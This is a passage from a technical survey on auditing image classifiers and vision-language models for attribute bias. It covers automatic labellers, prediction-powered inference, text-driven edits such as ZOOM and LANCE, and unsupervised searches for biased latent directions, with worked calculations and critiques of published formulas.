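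Lu and Zhong also report that the model matched a majority vote 89.1% of the time. That figure overstates the model's accuracy, partly because its own label was one of the three votes. Nobody reviewed the cases in which it agreed with the original label either, so any mistakes it shared with the CelebA annotators count as correct.

Results on generated faces are similarly mixed. *BiasIG* (2026) tested automatic labellers on 1,000 generated images that ten trained annotators had labelled. CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a phrase, is the oldest labeller shown here.

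| Labeller | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2% | 88.5% | 32.4% |
| InternVL | 100.0% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| InternVL after further training | 100.0% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

A labeller that is excellent for one attribute can therefore be useless for another. The 100% figure for sex also may not hold for androgynous faces, because it is an average over faces whose sex is mostly clear.

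Ordinary attribute classifiers can also vary in accuracy between attributes and categories. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) used FairFace's classifier on generated faces and reported accuracies of 97% for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age. The researchers excluded the Latino/Hispanic and Indian categories because the classifier did much worse on them. They compared the classifier's labels with the prompts used to generate the faces, so some apparent mistakes may be faces that didn't match their prompts.

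*Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) found that human annotators also miss attributes, omitting age group, gender and hair colour in some images where vision-language models detected them. Before choosing a labeller, an auditor can test several on a collection with careful hand labels, such as *Face4FairShifts* (2025). At least three of its 66 trained annotators labelled each image for 15 facial attributes, including hair and beards.

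For objects, *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) reports that a human checker accepted 960 of 1,040 labels (92.3%) from a vision-language model. Most of the rejected labels involved a debatable boundary, such as whether a logo counted as brand text. The checker was one of the paper's authors and reviewed the model's labels instead of labelling from scratch, which makes agreement more likely. The researchers also found that different labellers gave correlated bias results. This suggests that the results don't depend on one model's quirks, although all the labellers could share the same mistakes.

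Subjective attributes are poorly suited to automatic labelling. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) asked vision-language models whether personality traits applied to people in photographs. The models tended to assign positive traits to people with lighter skin and negative traits to people with darker skin. An auditor who used such a model to label faces as "friendly" could find an effect of skin colour that came entirely from the labeller.

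In medicine, the effect of skin tone on performance depends on the model. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) found that SkinGPT-4 did worse on darker skin, whereas *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* found that ChatGPT-4o performed similarly across skin types. Both results concern diagnosis, so an auditor would still have to test how well either model labels a visible property such as redness.

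Despite these weaknesses, automatic labels make it possible to audit some datasets that are too large for people to label in full. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, marked more than 276 million people in a collection of web images and labelled their perceived gender and race automatically. At 1.2 cents per rating, having a human rate just one attribute of each person once would have cost about $3.3 million.

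### Correcting the result with a hand-labelled subset

An auditor can use a labeller without trusting it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that applies the labeller to every image, has people label a random subset, and uses the subset to estimate how far the automatic result is off. For an error rate, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde{f}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i)$$

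The first sum covers the N images without hand labels, and the second covers the n images with them. Both f and f̃ are 1 if the target classifier disagrees with the automatic label, and y is 1 if it disagrees with the hand label.

Suppose people label 1,000 images drawn at random from 8,000. On the other 7,000, the classifier disagrees with the labeller 4.0% of the time. In the subset, it disagrees with people on 10.0% of the images and with the labeller on 4.2%. The corrected error rate is

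$$4.0\% + (10.0\% - 4.2\%) = 9.8\%$$

The hand labels alone would have given 10.0%. The correction lowers this slightly because the automatic error rate was a little higher on the subset than on the other images, which suggests that the random draw included slightly too many difficult images.

The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{f-y}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}}$$

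where the first variance is that of the difference between the two kinds of label, and the second is that of the automatic result. If all of the labeller's mistakes coincide with the classifier's, the interval is about ±1.5 percentage points. With the 1,000 hand labels alone, it would be ±1.9, and about 1,500 hand-labelled images would be necessary to reach ±1.5. The labeller therefore saves the work on about 500 images.

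Labelling all 8,000 images by hand would give a precision of ±0.7 points. So most of the reduction to 1,000 images comes from accepting a less precise answer, which the auditor could also do without an automatic labeller.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the method, and each affects how an auditor should organise the work.

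1. The hand-labelled images come from the same population as the rest. A random draw ensures this, but choosing the clearest images doesn't. With transects, the auditor should draw whole grids (125 grids of eight images make 1,000) and bootstrap over grids, because the interval above treats images as independent.
2. The labeller has not learned from the hand-labelled subset. An auditor who improves a labeller with further training, as *BiasIG* did, needs other hand labels for the correction. Song and colleagues showed with housing prices that using the same data twice makes the intervals too narrow.
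3. All the other quantities in the calculation are available for every image. This causes trouble for a regression of errors on hair length, makeup and age, because those values are also labels, and automatic ones may be wrong.

One way to avoid the third difficulty is to group the images by the hair score the auditor chose when generating them, which is known for every image. The corrected error rates then measure the effect of the edit, which may be smaller than the effect of visibly longer hair because some edits fail.

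The method also treats the hand labels as correct, so it will reproduce any bias in them. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, a widely used set of dermatology images labelled for visible signs of disease. Within the same disease, the odds that annotators had marked redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. For example, if they marked it on half of the light-skinned images, they would mark it on about 15% of the dark-skinned ones. Some of the missing labels may be oversights. A model that Li and colleagues trained on SkinCon showed the same pattern on new images, so its agreement with the annotators would not reveal such oversights. If the annotators of the subset also overlook redness on dark skin, the correction will leave the bias in place.

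### Correcting a comparison between groups

Most audits compare error rates between groups, and applying one correction to all images may not fix the comparison. In the hair example, the measured rates were 4% for short hair and 5% for long hair, while the true rates were 10% and 5%. If the groups are equally large, the labeller understates the overall error rate by three points. Adding three points to both groups gives 7% and 8%, so short hair still appears to have the lower error rate. Correcting each group with its own hand labels adds six points for short hair and none for long hair, which recovers the true rates.

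*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the same point about comparing AI models, where a correction that works for one model may not work as well for another. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) adds that a labeller's quality usually varies across inputs, so pooling all of its labels into a single correction can make an estimate worse. The paper recommends using automatic labels only where they are informative.

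Correcting each group separately requires enough hand labels in every group. With 500 per group and true error rates of 10% and 5%, the hand labels alone would estimate the five-point gap with a 95% interval of a little over three points either side. A subset large enough to estimate the overall error rate may be too small to estimate the rate for short-haired women with dark skin.

### How many hand labels the correction saves

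The saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the errors measured with hand labels and those measured with automatic ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no scores like these and random sampling, no unbiased correction can make each hand label worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. The auditor can therefore save at most a fraction ρ² of the hand labels, even with unlimited automatic ones. The table applies this to the classifier that errs on 100 of 1,000 images and the labeller that errs on 60.

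| Images that both get wrong | Measured error rate | Largest saving in hand labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.0% | 38% |
| 30 | 10.0% | 44% |
| 6 (as chance would give) | 14.8% | 55% |
| 0 | 16.0% | 58% |

Even when the measured rate happens to be right, the auditor still needs more than half of the hand labels to confirm it. A more accurate automatic labeller would save more of them. If it made only 20 mistakes, and these overlapped with the classifier's mistakes only by chance, it would save at most 81% of the hand labels.

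Angelopoulos and colleagues found a similar range across six applications, where the corrected method needed 15% to 60% fewer hand labels than using hand labels alone. To establish that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, for example, it needed 189 hand-labelled images instead of 449, or 58% fewer. Treating the automatic values as correct gave intervals that missed the true answer every time.

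Dorner and colleagues show that an automatic labeller can't reduce the number of hand labels needed by more than half if it is no more accurate than the classifier under test. In their experiments with language models, the reduction rarely exceeded half even when the labeller was somewhat better. The reduction may be larger for a narrow classifier, since a large vision-language model could be much better at the same task. A labeller is unlikely to have that advantage over a very good classifier.

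A poor automatic labeller can make the estimate less precise than one from hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the labeller's contribution by a weight between 0, which ignores the labeller, and 1, which gives the original method. The auditor estimates the best weight from the hand-labelled subset. In large samples, the result is never less precise than an estimate from hand labels alone.

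With few hand labels, the estimated weight is itself unreliable. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when the weighted method helps. For values that follow a bell curve, the correlation between hand and automatic labels must exceed

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

which is 0.10 for 102 hand labels but 0.24 for 20. In an example with yes-or-no labels, no method was best throughout the plausible range of labeller accuracy at 20 hand labels, while the weighted method was best throughout at 50. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same hand labels to set the weight and to calculate the result tends to give intervals that are too narrow. They recommend splitting the labels into halves and swapping their roles. An audit that depends on a few dozen specialist labels may therefore gain little from a labeller unless there is already good evidence that it agrees with specialists.

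## Specifying attributes in text

An automatic labeller still has to score random faces before anyone can fit a direction for hair length. Describing the attribute in words removes this step. In Zero-shot Model Diagnosis (ZOOM; Luo et al., 2023), the auditor types phrases such as "a face with eyeglasses", and CLIP, which places images and text in the same space, connects each phrase to the generator.

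### From a phrase to StyleSpace channels

ZOOM borrows its directions from StyleCLIP, an editing method for StyleGAN. The version it uses computes a direction as follows:

1. Take the CLIP embedding of "a face with eyeglasses" and subtract the embedding of "a face". This removes what the phrases have in common and leaves a text difference, Δt, that stands for the glasses.
2. Find out what each StyleSpace channel does in CLIP's terms. Generate 100 pairs of images in which only that channel differs, and average the differences between their CLIP embeddings. These averages, one row per channel, form a relevance matrix.
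3. Multiply the matrix by Δt. The result for each channel is its relevance, r, which is large when moving the channel changes images in the direction the text describes.
4. Set the weak channels to zero and use the remaining relevances as the attribute direction.

The second step is slow but is needed only once per generator. In *StyleCLIP*, Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021) report that it takes about four hours on one consumer graphics card, after which each edit takes 72 milliseconds. They also average each phrase over a bank of sentence templates ("a cropped photo of…", "a bad photo of…"), because a single wording gives a noisier embedding.

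The method assumes that a change in text and the matching change in images point in roughly the same direction in CLIP's space, and that one direction works for every face. Patashnik and colleagues have some evidence for the second assumption. They trained one network per phrase to choose a separate step for each face, and the steps for different faces were similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.84 for eight phrases. A shared direction is convenient for an audit because every face gets the same kind of edit.

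The cutoff in the last step affects how many other attributes change along with the intended one. In *StyleCLIP*'s example of grey hair, a high cutoff changes only the hair colour, while a lower one also adds wrinkles and alters the shape of the face. But a high cutoff weakens the edit, and an attribute such as age requires changing many channels at once. *Predict Prevent and Evaluate* (2022) objects that people have to find suitable settings by trial and error in each case. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) criticise the relevance matrix because it describes the effect of moving one channel at a time. An edit moves many channels together, and their joint effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

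### A missing absolute value

The cutoff appears differently in the two papers. *StyleCLIP* keeps a channel if the size of its relevance reaches the threshold, whatever its sign:

$$\Delta s_c = \begin{cases} r_c & \text{if } |r_c| \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The corresponding equation in the ZOOM paper has no absolute value, so it keeps a channel only if r itself reaches the threshold. Suppose three channels have relevances of 0.30, −0.40 and 0.05 to eyeglasses, and the threshold is 0.10. *StyleCLIP*'s rule gives the direction (0.30, −0.40, 0), and ZOOM's printed rule gives (0.30, 0, 0). The printed rule discards the most relevant channel because glasses appear when its value is lowered rather than raised.

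The printed rule also makes opposite edits inconsistent. Reversing Δt reverses the sign of every relevance, so under the printed rule the directions for adding and removing glasses have no channel in common, whereas *StyleCLIP*'s rule makes them exact opposites.

The missing absolute value is probably a slip in the notation. Patashnik and colleagues also omit it in their prose, where they describe ignoring channels whose relevance "falls below a threshold", but their equation includes it. *Robust Text-driven Image Editing Method that Adaptively Explores Directions in Latent Spaces* (2023) also includes it when restating the rule. Anyone implementing ZOOM from the paper should put the absolute value back.

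### Searching for the edit strengths

At this point an auditor could move every face by a fixed step, as Denton and colleagues did with their directions. ZOOM instead searches for the strength of each edit that most changes the classifier's answer. For a face with style values s and attribute directions Δs₁, Δs₂ and so on, the edited image is

$$\hat{x} = G\Big(s + \sum_k w_k\,\Delta s_k\Big)$$

and the search adjusts only the strengths w. It starts from the unedited face and follows the gradient of a combined loss:

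$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \alpha L_{\text{target}} + \beta L_{\text{structure}} + \gamma L_{\text{attribute}}$$

The first term falls as the target classifier's output moves towards the opposite answer. The second penalises changes in the image's structure, so that the result stays recognisably close to the original. The third penalises changes in the target attribute, the property the classifier is supposed to detect.

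Without the third term, the search could succeed by making the face look old, which is the easiest way to make an age classifier answer "old". The classifier would then be right to change its answer. ZOOM is meant to find edits that change the answer without changing the apparent age. It has no human rating of age to hold constant, so it uses CLIP to check whether the age has changed.

### What the sensitivity score measures

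To compare attributes, Luo and colleagues run the search along one direction at a time. The sensitivity to attribute k is the average absolute change in the classifier's score after the search:

$$h_k = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big|f(x) - f(\hat{x}_k)\big|$$

They then normalise the values for all the attributes and plot them as a histogram.

This expectation is an average of worst-case effects, not typical ones. Suppose ordinary glasses move a classifier's score by 0.05 and enormous dark ones move it by 0.60. An audit with a fixed, moderate step would give 0.05, while ZOOM would give something near 0.60 if its search reached the dark glasses and the penalties allowed them. ZOOM's result is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how much glasses matter for the people who will be photographed.

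Because the score averages absolute changes, it also omits the direction of the effect and includes noise. Searching for the largest change makes the noise problem worse.

Normalising the sensitivities removes their scale. If one classifier has raw sensitivities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 to three attributes, and another has 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, their histograms are identical, although the first is ten times as sensitive to each attribute. A histogram can therefore rank the attributes for one classifier, but the auditor needs the raw values to compare two classifiers, or one classifier before and after retraining.

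### The tests of ZOOM

In the most informative test, Luo and colleagues deliberately biased an age classifier by training it on 20,200 images in which bangs were associated with youth. ZOOM's histogram showed that the classifier depended on bangs. This is better evidence than an audit of an ordinary classifier, where nobody knows in advance which attributes should rank highest.

This was a fairly easy case, though. Bangs are a visible, local feature, and Wu and colleagues had already found several StyleSpace channels that control only bangs. The planted correlation was strong, and bangs were on the list of attributes to test. The result doesn't show that ZOOM would detect a weak dependence on something diffuse, such as a tired expression, or a dependence on an attribute that nobody had listed.

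A second test compared ZOOM with a supervised audit that edited faces using AttGAN, a network that learns from labelled photographs how to change attributes. The two methods agreed on which attributes mattered. Since AttGAN's edits don't come from CLIP, this agreement makes it less likely that the rankings result from a quirk of CLIP's directions. The comparison is only possible for attributes that already have labels, and auditors need ZOOM least for those.

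Luo and colleagues also report that the rate at which the search flipped the classifier's decision rose from 61.95% to 92.91% as they allowed more attributes and more iterations. This increase reflects the search more than the classifier, because with more attributes and more time the search can find a way to change nearly any decision. A flip counts against the classifier only if people would still give the edited face its original label.

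The team asked 34 participants about the images. This is a reasonable way to learn whether the edits are convincing in general, but it can't show whether the images in another audit, made with different phrases and a different generator, are convincing.

### Whether the method needs no manual annotation

Luo and colleagues present ZOOM as a way to diagnose a classifier without a test set or labelling. This is correct in a narrow sense, because nobody has to rate 5,000 random faces to get a direction or label the edited images to produce a histogram. But much of the human work has moved into the 400 million pairs of images and text that CLIP learned from.

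The user must also think of the attributes. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed only after labelling that their generator had added earrings to some faces. A ZOOM user who didn't think of earrings would get a histogram without them, and nothing would show that they were missing. Two later groups criticise this reliance on the user. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) object in *LANCE* that the user has to list every attribute of interest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), who include several of ZOOM's developers, write in *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* that relying on the user's knowledge can bias the diagnosis.

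Wang and colleagues therefore reverse the order, first finding edits that change the prediction and then naming them. A language model supplies a list of candidate attributes, and CLIP compares the difference between the original and edited images with the text difference for each candidate. The method reports the best matches and, to avoid synonyms, marks down candidates that resemble a name it has already chosen. An auditor may discover an attribute that nobody suspected. But each name is only CLIP's closest match from the list, so if the true cue isn't there, the report will contain something similar and perhaps misleading.

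A more serious problem is that ZOOM uses CLIP to define the edits, to keep the target attribute from changing during the search, and to score how purely each edit changes its intended attribute. Suppose CLIP associates eyeglasses with age, as some generators do. The "eyeglasses" direction may then also add a few wrinkles, and CLIP may count them as part of wearing glasses rather than as a change in age. The search will strengthen the edit as long as the wrinkles help change the age classifier's output. The histogram will then show a large sensitivity to eyeglasses even if the classifier responds only to wrinkles, and CLIP's purity scores may not reveal the error.

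CLIP may also be unreliable for keeping age fixed, since it got most ages wrong on the generated images in *BiasIG*. It may do better in ZOOM, where it only has to tell young from old rather than choose among several age groups. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that apparent age stayed fixed because CLIP's output did.

Checking this by hand costs little compared with the labelling that ZOOM avoids. For each of ten attributes, people could look at 100 pairs of images and say whether the named attribute changed and whether the target attribute stayed the same. With five raters per pair, that makes 10,000 ratings, or $120 at the 2020 rate of 1.2 cents each. Raters could also say what else changed, which would take longer but might reveal the earrings.

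### Editing photographs with a diffusion model

ZOOM can edit only what its generator can make. Patashnik and colleagues turned tigers into lions easily but had less success turning them into wolves, and a StyleGAN trained on faces can't produce a dog sled. Diffusion models trained on captioned images cover far more subjects and take text as their ordinary input. Prabhu and colleagues used one to build LANCE, which tests classifiers on edited photographs:

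1. A captioning model describes a test photograph.
2. A language model rewrites one part of the caption: the subject, an object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (a photo becomes a sculpture, for instance). It learned to do this from about 600 examples that GPT-3.5 had written.
3. A filter discards rewrites that come too close in meaning to the correct label or to the words they replace.
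4. Stable Diffusion works backwards from the photograph to the noise that would reproduce it, then generates the image again under the rewritten caption. To preserve the layout, it reuses some of the internal attention maps from the original.
5. CLIP checks that the image changed in the same direction as the caption. Images that fail this check are discarded.
6. The classifier under test labels the original and the edited image.

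The language model proposes the attributes, so the user no longer has to list them. LANCE also needs no gradients from the classifier, so it works on commercial services. Because it doesn't search for the most damaging edit, the drop in accuracy is an ordinary average. The proposals are limited to what a caption mentions and words can express, so LANCE would probably miss a faint watermark or an odd camera angle.

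Prabhu and colleagues tested four models on 15 kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They chose kinds for which classifiers often rely on context. As a control, they reconstructed each photograph without editing it, and as a baseline they replaced random words in the captions. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly. The last column is a calculation explained below.

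| Model | Original | Reconstructed | Random edits | LANCE | LANCE, if 5% of labels no longer apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 | 77.9 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 | 83.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 | 85.5 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 48.3 | 50.8 |

The reconstructions hardly changed accuracy, so passing a photograph through the diffusion model does little harm by itself. The editing step could still lower accuracy, since it alters the images much more. On FID, a measure of the distance between two sets of images, the reconstructions were 13.6 from the originals and the LANCE images 55.4. The random edits are a better comparison because they were almost as far from the originals, at 51.6. All four models still did better on them than on the LANCE images, so some of the drop seems to come from what the edits depict.

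In LANCE, Prabhu and colleagues read 500 rewritten captions and found that 89% made the intended type of change. They also asked 15 outside respondents to rate 50 edited images, and they looked through all 781 images for offensive or stereotyped results.

The respondents rated the images 4.2 out of 5 for realism and 3.7 for matching the requested edit. They thought the original label was still plausible for 95% of the images. The remaining 5% matters when the effect being measured is about five percentage points. If an edit turns a typewriter into a stapler, the label "space bar" no longer applies, and a classifier is correct to stop giving it.

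If 5% of the labels no longer applied and a model never gave the old label on those images, its accuracy on the others would be the LANCE figure divided by 0.95, shown in the last column of the table. ResNet-50's drop would shrink from 5.8 points to 2 and ConvNeXt's would disappear, but CLIP would still lose more than five points. This is the worst case, and the 5% comes from only 50 images, but an error rate that would be harmless in a training set can account for much of a result in an audit. People could settle the question by checking the label on all 781 images, which would cost about $47 for five ratings each at the 2020 rate.

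The comparison between types of edit has a similar weakness. Changing the background affected the models' confidence most, but background edits were also rated the least successful, at 3.3 out of 5, partly because the diffusion model sometimes altered the wrong region. If that region contained the object, a fall in confidence is weak evidence that the classifier depends on the background.

Attributes are also entangled in diffusion models. Prabhu and colleagues used a language model to change a single word of the text each time, but the image model also changed other attributes it associated with the new word. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race, and "stylish" could add makeup.

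### Generating new images instead of editing old ones

Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) show in *Dataset Interfaces* how misleading those associations can be. They asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the resulting images as plates. An auditor might have concluded that the classifier can't recognise a plate against grass.

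The cause was the lack of food on the plates. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but Stable Diffusion almost always drew empty ones, whether or not the prompt mentioned grass. When Vendrow and colleagues generated plates like those in ImageNet, accuracy was 90% without grass and 75% with it, compared with 6% for empty plates. They then photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and on grass, and the classifier's answers confirmed that the missing food was the problem.

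To make plates that resemble ImageNet's, they used Textual Inversion, which learns a new "word" for the diffusion model from example images. They learned one for each ImageNet class and put it into ordinary prompts, such as "a photo of a [plate] in the grass". They then compared two groups of images meant to differ only in the named property. The images aren't matched in pairs, as the versions of a face in a transect are, so other differences have to be averaged out.

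The user still names the property to test, and CLIP checks each image for both the object and the property. To set the cutoff for each property, the team looked at small samples of images with different CLIP scores and chose the lowest score at which every sampled image showed the property. The cutoff for the object was the 20th percentile of scores for real ImageNet photographs, so a fifth of them would fail. Such a strict filter keeps bad images out, but it also removes unusual ones, on which a classifier may be most likely to fail.

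Workers on Mechanical Turk then checked the results. Five workers viewed each grid of 48 images and selected those that showed a given object or property. They selected the generated images more often than images from a web search for the same phrase, and the CLIP filter raised the rate further. Answering one question per image is much less work than rating eight attributes, but it provides less information, because a worker who confirms that a picture shows a plate and grass has no reason to mention that the plate is empty.

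### Recent audits, and what people check in them

Since 2025, researchers have automated more of the procedure. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that proposes an attribute, generates images to test it, and revises its conclusion for up to ten rounds. To check a conclusion, the agent generates two groups of images and predicts how the model will score them. For example, if it suspects that a teddy-bear detector relies on educational settings, it generates one group of teddy bears in such settings and another group elsewhere. If the scores don't match the prediction, the agent starts again with the new evidence.

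This is an improvement on a fixed list of attributes because a wrong hypothesis can fail. But a correct prediction doesn't prove that the attribute has the right name. If the generator puts a child in every classroom and the detector responds to children, "educational settings" will still predict the scores well. Someone would have to look at the images, or generate images of an empty classroom, to discover that the detector was responding to children.

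Editing has also become cheap. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), which uses edited photographs to train vision-language models, attempted 5,079 edits through a commercial service, and 4,396 succeeded. The whole run took about 17 hours and cost 643 yuan (roughly $90). That is a little under two cents per attempt, not much more than a single hand rating cost in 2020.

Many edits still fail stricter checks. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), 209 of 400 candidates passed the automated filters. At that pass rate and the price above, 8,000 usable images would take about 15,300 attempts and cost about $270, compared with $3,840 for labelling them by hand.

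One kind of automatic check measures where the image changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits images with recent commercial-grade editors, including FLUX.2 and Gemini Image. A detector and a segmentation model then outline the object that was supposed to change. The image passes only if enough changed inside the outline and little changed outside it. This would catch an edit that replaced seagulls with pigeons and also repainted the sky. It works less well for hair, because an edit can change both the colour and the length while staying inside the outline. It is of little use for apparent age, which involves the whole face.

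Other checks look for effects of the editing itself. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* asks the editor to reproduce an image without changing its content, much as LANCE does with its reconstructions. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that models trained on scans with lesions erased could learn to treat any trace of editing as a sign that no lesion was present. Adding scans edited at random locations cut the resulting false denials by more than half, to 16.0% or 23.2% depending on the training recipe.

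A gradient-based search can also change the classifier's answer through alterations that nobody can see. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) guards against this by measuring whether the answer changes on a smoothed classifier, which is less sensitive to tiny alterations. Like ZOOM's test with bangs, it uses a planted correlation in CelebA, here between blond hair and women, but it generates the images with Stable Diffusion 3.

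In some recent work, a person makes the final decision. *SABRE* (2026), which builds tests for vision-language models from generated and edited images, admits a candidate to the test only after a person verifies it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) shows a person each original beside its edited version, and the person chooses whether to use the edit for retraining or discard it. In most of its experiments, a second network replaces the person. That network learned from data without the planted correlation, so it can detect whether an edit changed the true class. An auditor who doesn't yet know which correlation to remove can't train such a network and has to ask people.

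## Searching a fixed generator for directions that change the prediction

An audit that starts from typed phrases or fitted directions can test only the attributes that a person or a language model has proposed. Li and Xu instead look for an attribute that changes a trained classifier's predictions and that nobody listed in advance. They represent the attribute as a hyperplane in latent space, as supervised audits do, but have no labels to fit it to. They start with a random hyperplane and adjust it until moving along its normal changes the prediction strongly. A person then looks at the images to identify the attribute.

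### The total variation loss

The generator and the classifier stay fixed during the search, which repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random latent vector and project it onto the current hyperplane.
2. Generate a strip of images at evenly spaced positions along the normal, on both sides of the hyperplane. For faces, Li and Xu used six positions between −3 and 3.
3. Run the target classifier on the strip and compute a loss from its predictions.
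4. Follow the gradient of the loss to adjust the hyperplane's normal and offset. Li and Xu ran 1,000 rounds.

The total variation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_V = -\log\left(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}|p_{i+1} - p_i|\right)$$

where p is the classifier's prediction for each of the N images in the strip. Suppose four images get predictions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The steps between them are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, which average 0.267, so the loss is 1.32. If the predictions were nearly flat, with steps of 0.01, the loss would be 4.61. The logarithm makes the gradient steeper when the predictions hardly change, which probably helps a search that starts from a random direction.

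A low loss doesn't imply a steady effect. Predictions of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 change by 0.8 at each step and have a loss of 0.22, much lower than the steady rise's 1.32. A sudden jump (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9) has the same loss as the steady rise, because its steps also add up to 0.8.

Li and Xu's results suggest that such swings occur. In one set of tests, the prediction changed by an average of 0.13 between neighbouring images on strips of 20. If the predictions lay between 0 and 1, one that only rose or only fell could change by at most 1 along a strip, but these changed by a total of about 2.5 on average. The auditor should therefore plot the predictions along several strips before describing an attribute as raising or lowering the score.

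### Keeping the search away from the target attribute

As with ZOOM, a search for a gender classifier's biases could succeed simply by changing the apparent gender of the face. Li and Xu discourage this with an orthogonalisation penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_\perp = w_b \cdot w_t + \sum_{k \in K} w_b \cdot w_k$$

The three kinds of normal are those for the attribute being sought (b), the target attribute (t), and any attributes the auditor already knows about (K). The search minimises the total variation loss plus this penalty multiplied by a weight, which was 100 for faces.

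As printed, the penalty has the wrong minimum. Two unit normals that point in opposite directions have a dot product of −1, the lowest possible value, but they describe the same attribute. Reversing a normal only reverses the order of the images in the strip. The printed formula would therefore favour a reversed copy of the target attribute's normal. Neither the paper's main text nor its appendix adds absolute values to the penalty, although the evaluation measures have them. Li and Xu's code probably differs from the formula, because the directions they found for faces were almost perpendicular to the gender normal. Penalising the absolute value or the square of each dot product would correct the formula.

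The penalty also needs labels, because the normals for the target and known attributes come from supervised fitting. For faces, Li and Xu took these normals from Shen and colleagues. The auditor can't avoid the labelling by fitting the target normal to the target classifier's own decisions. If a gender classifier relied on hair length, the fitted "gender" direction would include hair length, and the penalty would steer the search away from the dependence it should find.

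Even with good labels, the penalty could stop the search from finding an attribute that overlaps with the target. Li and Xu answer that the penalty is soft, so some overlap can remain. They also tried forcing the normals to be exactly perpendicular, but that made the search hard to optimise, and it failed to find the biased attribute. With the soft penalty, their search for biases in gender classifiers found a direction for baldness or hair length in W, but not in the more entangled space Z.

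### Tests with planted and unplanted biases

To test the search against known answers, Li and Xu trained classifiers on two simple image datasets, SmallNORB (toys such as cars and planes) and dSprites (hearts, squares and ellipses). They skewed the training data so that a second attribute agreed with the target attribute 90% of the time. For example, a shape classifier might see mostly large hearts and small squares. Variational autoencoders, which are generators trained together with an encoder, produced the images for the search from ten-dimensional latent spaces.

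Li and Xu compared the search with two methods that find directions without labels or gradients from the classifier. One treats each coordinate of the autoencoder's latent space as a candidate direction. The other, the Hessian Penalty, looks for directions whose effects on the image don't interact. For both methods, they discarded the candidate closest to the target attribute and kept the remaining one that changed the predictions most.

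The table gives the average absolute cosine between the direction each method found and the normals of the planted and target attributes. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The last row is a calculation of what chance would give, not a result from the paper.

| Method | SmallNORB: planted attribute | SmallNORB: target attribute | dSprites: planted attribute | dSprites: target attribute |
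|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single coordinates | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Hessian Penalty | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Li and Xu's search | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Random direction in ten dimensions | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Li and Xu rank the methods by the first cosine minus the second. On this measure their search did best in 52% of the SmallNORB settings and 37% of the dSprites settings, where the Hessian Penalty led with 41%. (They count 480 settings in all, but the attributes and autoencoders allow only 160 combinations, so the larger number may count each combination once per method.)

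The search clearly finds directions that avoid the target attribute, but their average cosine with the planted attribute is no higher than chance. On SmallNORB, strengthening the planted bias from a 75% to a 99% skew raised the cosine only from 0.23 to 0.25. These averages don't support the claim that the search accurately finds the planted attribute.

The cosine may be too strict a test. Some directions in an autoencoder's latent space may barely affect the image, and adding them to a good direction lowers the cosine without visibly changing the result. In a dSprites example that Li and Xu picked at random, a heart became an ellipse across the strip, which was the planted change, yet the cosine was only 0.05.

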